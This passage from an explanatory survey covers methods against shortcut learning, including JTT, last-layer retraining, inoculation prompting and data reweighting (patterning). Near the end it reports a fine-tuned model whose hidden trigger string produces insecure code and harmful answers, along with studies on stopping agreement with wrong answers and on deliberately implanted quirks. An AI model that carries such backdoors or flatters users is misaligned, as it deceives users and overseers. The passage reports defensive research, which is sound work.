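| MultiNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The gains had a price, since average accuracy with JTT fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

The group that ordinary training handled worst made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but 19.1% of the first network's mistakes. On MultiNLI, where JTT helped least, the corresponding figures were 1.0% and 2.2%. The final accuracy depended on how many examples from each group received extra weight, and hardly at all on which ones. When Liu and colleagues swapped each mistaken Waterbirds example for a random one from the same group, accuracy dropped by only 0.7 points.

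Training of the first network also has to stop at the right time. On Waterbirds, between 40 and 60 epochs worked well. With too much training, the network also fits the exceptions and makes few mistakes to collect. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out this failure.

Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the stopping time and the number of copies. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than ordinary training in the table. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled pictures were enough on Waterbirds, but the person labelling them must know to label the background.

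### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting, keeps the learned features fixed by freezing every layer of a trained network except the last. It then retrains the last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The network's output is a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer, so retraining can lower the shortcut's weights and raise the core feature's weights. This raised the worst-group accuracy of Vasudeva and colleagues' SGD network from under 1% to 71%.

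Retraining the last layer achieves little if the frozen layers do not supply the core feature, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, where the shortcut almost never fails. If separate neurons have learned the core feature and the shortcut, a new last layer could favour those for the core feature.

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) used one part of the training data to learn the features and another to retrain the classifier. The method compared favourably with group DRO and JTT on image and text tasks. It too needs group labels, at least for the validation set.

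*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* provides a way to estimate how much of the damage a new last layer can repair. Call a network "skewed" if it trained on data with a shortcut, and "clean" if it trained on the same data without one. The difference between their error rates on clean test pictures splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{er}(\text{skewed})-\operatorname{er}(\text{mixed})}_{\text{repaired by a clean last layer}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{er}(\text{mixed})-\operatorname{er}(\text{clean})}_{\text{left over}}$$

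The mixed network has the early layers of the skewed network and a last layer trained on clean data. The experiment covered four pretrained image networks and three datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. With strong shortcuts and the AdamW optimiser, the clean last layer removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error from skewed training in each of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. For example, a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds had an error rate of 18.2% after skewed training and 2.1% after clean training, and the clean last layer removed about 11 of the 16 percentage points of difference.

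These figures probably overstate how well Deep Feature Reweighting works in practice. The clean last layer was trained together with the rest of the network on a full clean dataset, whereas a practitioner usually has only a small balanced set and a network that is already trained. The networks had also learned useful features from ImageNet before they were trained on data containing the shortcut.

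The same study casts doubt on whether any general remedy can target particular layers. Where the network encoded the shortcut depended on the shortcut and the architecture. In a small vision transformer divided into six blocks, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding when the shortcut was a watermark. When it was a person's gender, the fifth block accounted for 59%. Raising or lowering the learning rate in selected blocks helped in some networks and not in others. Measurements of where the shortcut was encoded partly predicted this difference, but they did not predict the effect of changing weight decay. The doubt therefore applies to fixed rules about which layers to freeze or train more slowly, and much less to retraining the last layer.

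### Collecting features from several runs

If runs differ in what they learn, a practitioner can train several and keep all of their features. Suppose one run in three learns the core feature. The chance that at least one of five runs learns it is $1-(2/3)^5$, or about 87%. The practitioner joins the last hidden layers of the five networks into one list of features, $\phi(x)=(\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_5(x))$, and trains a new linear classifier on it.

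Yunis reproduced a 2023 finding by Zhang and Bottou about joining the features of several networks trained with different random seeds. On out-of-distribution image tasks, a linear classifier did much better with the joined features than with the features of one network that had more weights than all the smaller ones combined. The different seeds evidently led to features that the larger network missed.

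Deliberately making the networks differ had mixed results. Barring new networks from the weight directions that earlier ones had used worked on the digits and photographs, but here it did no better than random runs. Training the networks to differ in which inputs they represent as similar, as measured by CKA, did substantially better. But in language modelling, neither this approach nor three others did better than random runs.

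Practitioners can join networks in this way without knowing what the shortcut is, but they still need examples on which it fails, because a classifier trained on the original data could again give the shortcut most of the weight. Joining also adds nothing if every run misses the same feature. Scimeca and colleagues' networks all relied on colour, and where the choice of feature is that consistent, training with more seeds may help little.

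### Telling a language model about the shortcut

Practitioners usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. If the examples also contain unwanted behaviour, the model tends to learn both. In 2025, two groups proposed the same remedy under the name inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, their prompts included an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. They left this instruction out when they used the model.

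*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing the training prompts can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0 to 2. The test data reversed this relationship. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced test accuracy, but telling the model in the training prompts that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy. Replacing ambiance with an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, helped much less. The results are averages over at least ten seeds.

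In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) separated two traits that always occurred together in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered other questions in English but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

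Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This resembles gradient starvation, used deliberately. If a model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, the gradient on that word's score has size $1-p$. An instruction that raises the probability of a Spanish word from 10% to 99% cuts this gradient from 0.9 to 0.01.

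The method requires someone to describe the unwanted behaviour beforehand, and small changes in wording can matter. In another of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, which aimed to stop a model from agreeing with wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. How strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would work, with a correlation of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews.

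After inoculation, the model still represents the shortcut feature but no longer uses it by default. When instructed to use ambiance at test time, the fine-tuned model relied on it more than a model trained without inoculation did.

Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, works on the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. The practitioner finds a direction $u$, of length 1, that stands for the unwanted concept, and removes it from the activity $h$ throughout fine-tuning:

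$$h\;\leftarrow\;h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

Training then has to fit the examples without that concept. Tan and colleagues list this method among the alternatives to inoculation. Unlike inoculation, it requires access to the model's internals. Finding $u$ also requires knowing which concept to look for and how to locate it reliably.

### Designing data for a chosen result

JTT and group DRO depend on examples that contradict the shortcut. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to choose between rules even when the training data contains no such examples. They start from an observable $\phi$, which is any number that depends on the network's weights, such as its loss on a set of test questions. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained network that still fit the data well, and measure how $\phi$ varies with the loss $\ell_j$ on each training example:

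$$\chi_j=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big)$$

This is the example's susceptibility, $\chi_j$. If copies that do well on example $j$ also tend to have a high $\phi$, then $\chi_j$ is positive, and giving the example more weight should raise $\phi$.

Patterning inverts this calculation. Apart from constant factors, the smallest change in the examples' weights that shifts a single observable by $\Delta$ is $s_j=\Delta\,\chi_j/\sum_k\chi_k^2$. For three examples with susceptibilities 2, −1 and −1, lowering the observable by 0.6 requires weight changes of −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, which take the weights from 1 each to 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1. With several observables, a matrix replaces the division and accounts for overlap between the observables.

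The test case was Li and colleagues' task with strings of parentheses, where counting them and checking their nesting both fit the training data perfectly. According to the Bayesian theory behind patterning, training on $n$ examples favours solution 1 over solution 2 by odds of roughly $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are their learning coefficients. A solution's learning coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient. This explanation is close to Scimeca and colleagues' account based on the volume of weight space. It assumes that SGD ends up where Bayesian theory predicts, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis.

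The researchers looked for training strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. Strings such as "(())))", which are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, raised the nesting rule's coefficient more. A second type, with almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, was meant to raise the counting rule's coefficient more. Both rules reject all of these strings, so a network can't learn from them which rule is right. The researchers added one type or the other to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version, using ten seeds and ten shuffles of the data.

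| Training strings | Average accuracy on strings where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Networks score near 0% if they count and near 100% if they check nesting. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count, whatever their seed or shuffle. Steering them towards nesting was only partly successful. The calculation correctly identified "almost equal" strings as ones that would push networks towards nesting, but it predicted that they would raise the coefficient for counting, and they lowered the one for nesting instead.

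To find these strings, the researchers needed networks that had already learned each rule, and a test to tell them apart. Practitioners would need to know both rules beforehand, but they would not need training examples that contradict the wrong one.

The method can also target a mechanism inside a network. In a language model with three million parameters, Wang and Murfet changed how much tokens that continue a repeated sequence counted in the training loss. Removing these tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them four times made the heads form earlier, and models often had three heads, compared with one or occasionally two in normal training.

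### A test on a larger model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In open collections of such pairs, people preferred the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong bias toward longer answers.

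RM-Bench measures reliance on style by rewriting right and wrong answers in plainer or more elaborate styles. The researchers wanted the model to do worse when style favoured the right answer and better when it favoured the wrong one. They computed weights for 74,508 training pairs, retrained the model, and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Reward model | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer | RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark |
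|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three observables, the gap between the first and third columns shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on answers of the same style did not improve, so the model relied less on the shortcut but did not get better at judging content. The effect varied by subject. When style favoured the wrong answer, accuracy rose by 36 points on chat questions but only 0.3 points on computer code.

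The intervention also had an effect that nobody had specified. On RM-Bench safety questions that deserve a full answer rather than a refusal, accuracy fell by 44.1 points in the cases where style favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting it to 1 reduced the loss to 13.3 points without weakening the main result. Using 15 observables, one for each combination of subject and style, reduced the loss to 1.7 points but caused a larger drop on the separate benchmark.

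The same weights, without recalculation, also produced gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on models of the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, needs no training and had produced a gain of 13.2 points on another model.

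The theory covers only small changes to the data, and these changes were large. About 5% of the weights in the three-observable version were negative, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They also consulted both benchmarks when choosing the target, so there was no fully independent test. Still, across five seeds, the reweighting reduced the reliance of a model of practical size on a known shortcut.

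### Shortcuts nobody has identified

All these successes involve a feature that was already known. Patterning can in principle address any bias that a benchmark measures, but someone has to build the benchmark. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that JTT requires practitioners to know about the shortcut and define the groups based on it, which may be difficult in real applications.

A practitioner who suspects that the training data contains a trigger can sometimes limit its effects without identifying it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code that was insecure whenever a particular string appeared in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the string also triggered harmful answers to unrelated questions. An inoculation instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token", without identifying it, largely prevented the harmful answers. Instructions that mentioned no trigger were much less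 effective.

Practitioners who don't suspect a particular shortcut have weaker options. They can join several networks to widen the range of features available, but they still need suitable test data to choose among them. They could also look for a common theme in the examples that a briefly trained network misclassifies. On Waterbirds, they might notice that many of these show waterbirds on land. This would reveal the shortcut, provided the data contains exceptions to it and people can recognise the theme.

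Practitioners are further from controlling the whole representation, because getting the desired behaviour settles only part of what a network contains. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a quirk in order to test methods for detecting it. Even when the quirk was equally strong, changing how the researchers generated the training data substantially changed how easy the models were to interpret. The comparison covered only a few models because of the cost. Its result agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that the order of tasks can change a representation while barely affecting the answers. Wang and Murfet's attempt to suppress induction heads also changed how the model's attention units responded to numbers and parts of words.

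### Explaining one particular run

Data attribution aims to identify which training examples gave a model a feature, which would help developers correct a finished model. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term covers two questions that researchers often confuse. The first is how an example affects models on average if developers reshuffle the data and train again. The second is how that example affected a specific model, given the training run that produced it.

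The single-weight model with examples A and B shows why the answers differ. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B moved the weight from 0 to +0.01. Without A it would have ended at +0.1, and without B at −0.1.

| | Effect of A on the final weight | Effect of B on the final weight |
|---|---|---|
| This run (A, then B) | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| The other order (B, then A) | −0.11 | +0.09 |
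| Average over both orders | −0.10 | +0.10 |

On average, the two examples matter equally. In either run, the later example matters more.

The difference can be much larger when runs split between two rules. Suppose removing some sentences from the grammar data lowers the share of runs that learn the hierarchical rule from 50% to 40%. The average effect is 10 percentage points, but in any single run that settles on a rule, the removal either changes the rule or does not. The average is the right guide for someone preparing data for future models, but an investigator cannot use it to explain why a model already in use follows the linear rule.

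Patterning falls between the two. It measures susceptibilities around one finished network, then uses them to choose data for new runs. The reward model improved across five seeds and at other sizes, so the measurements must have captured something the runs had in common. Measurements from one network might transfer less well for a feature that depends on the seed.

### From prediction to design

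Biderman and colleagues argue that developers rely too heavily on correcting models after training, and that researchers should study how training produces a behaviour in the first place. They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each of which builds on the one before:

1. **Predicting** a property of the finished model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts.
2. **Intervening** during a run that is heading for a bad outcome.
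3. **Designing** a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

Developers can already predict a model's loss from its size and the computing power used to train it, but they are much less able to predict its biases and other behaviours. By this standard, Marty and colleagues' formula for the dataset size at which networks switch features is a prediction, and the parentheses experiment is a partial success at design. JTT is harder to classify because it lets a first run go wrong and corrects the next one. Biderman and colleagues also warn that these abilities are signs of understanding, not understanding itself. Someone could find a recipe that works by trying enough settings, without knowing why it works or when it will fail.

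Some researchers argue that a useful theory of training is possible despite its randomness, because thermodynamics and genetics make reliable statistical predictions about random processes. This argument seems sound for the experiments on grammar and parentheses, where nobody could predict which rule a particular run would learn, but the training data shifted the odds in a repeatable way.

Biderman and colleagues give an image generator as an example of an unsolved design problem. Suppose its developers want it to show women in each profession as often as employment statistics record. Matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and no known training method produces the intended result. Biderman and colleagues cite a possible lead from Hall and colleagues, who found that image classifiers exaggerate a bias in their data mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise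 than the class the classifier is supposed to predict. If the same holds for image generators, developers would have to measure how available each feature is to the network as well as how often it appears in the data.
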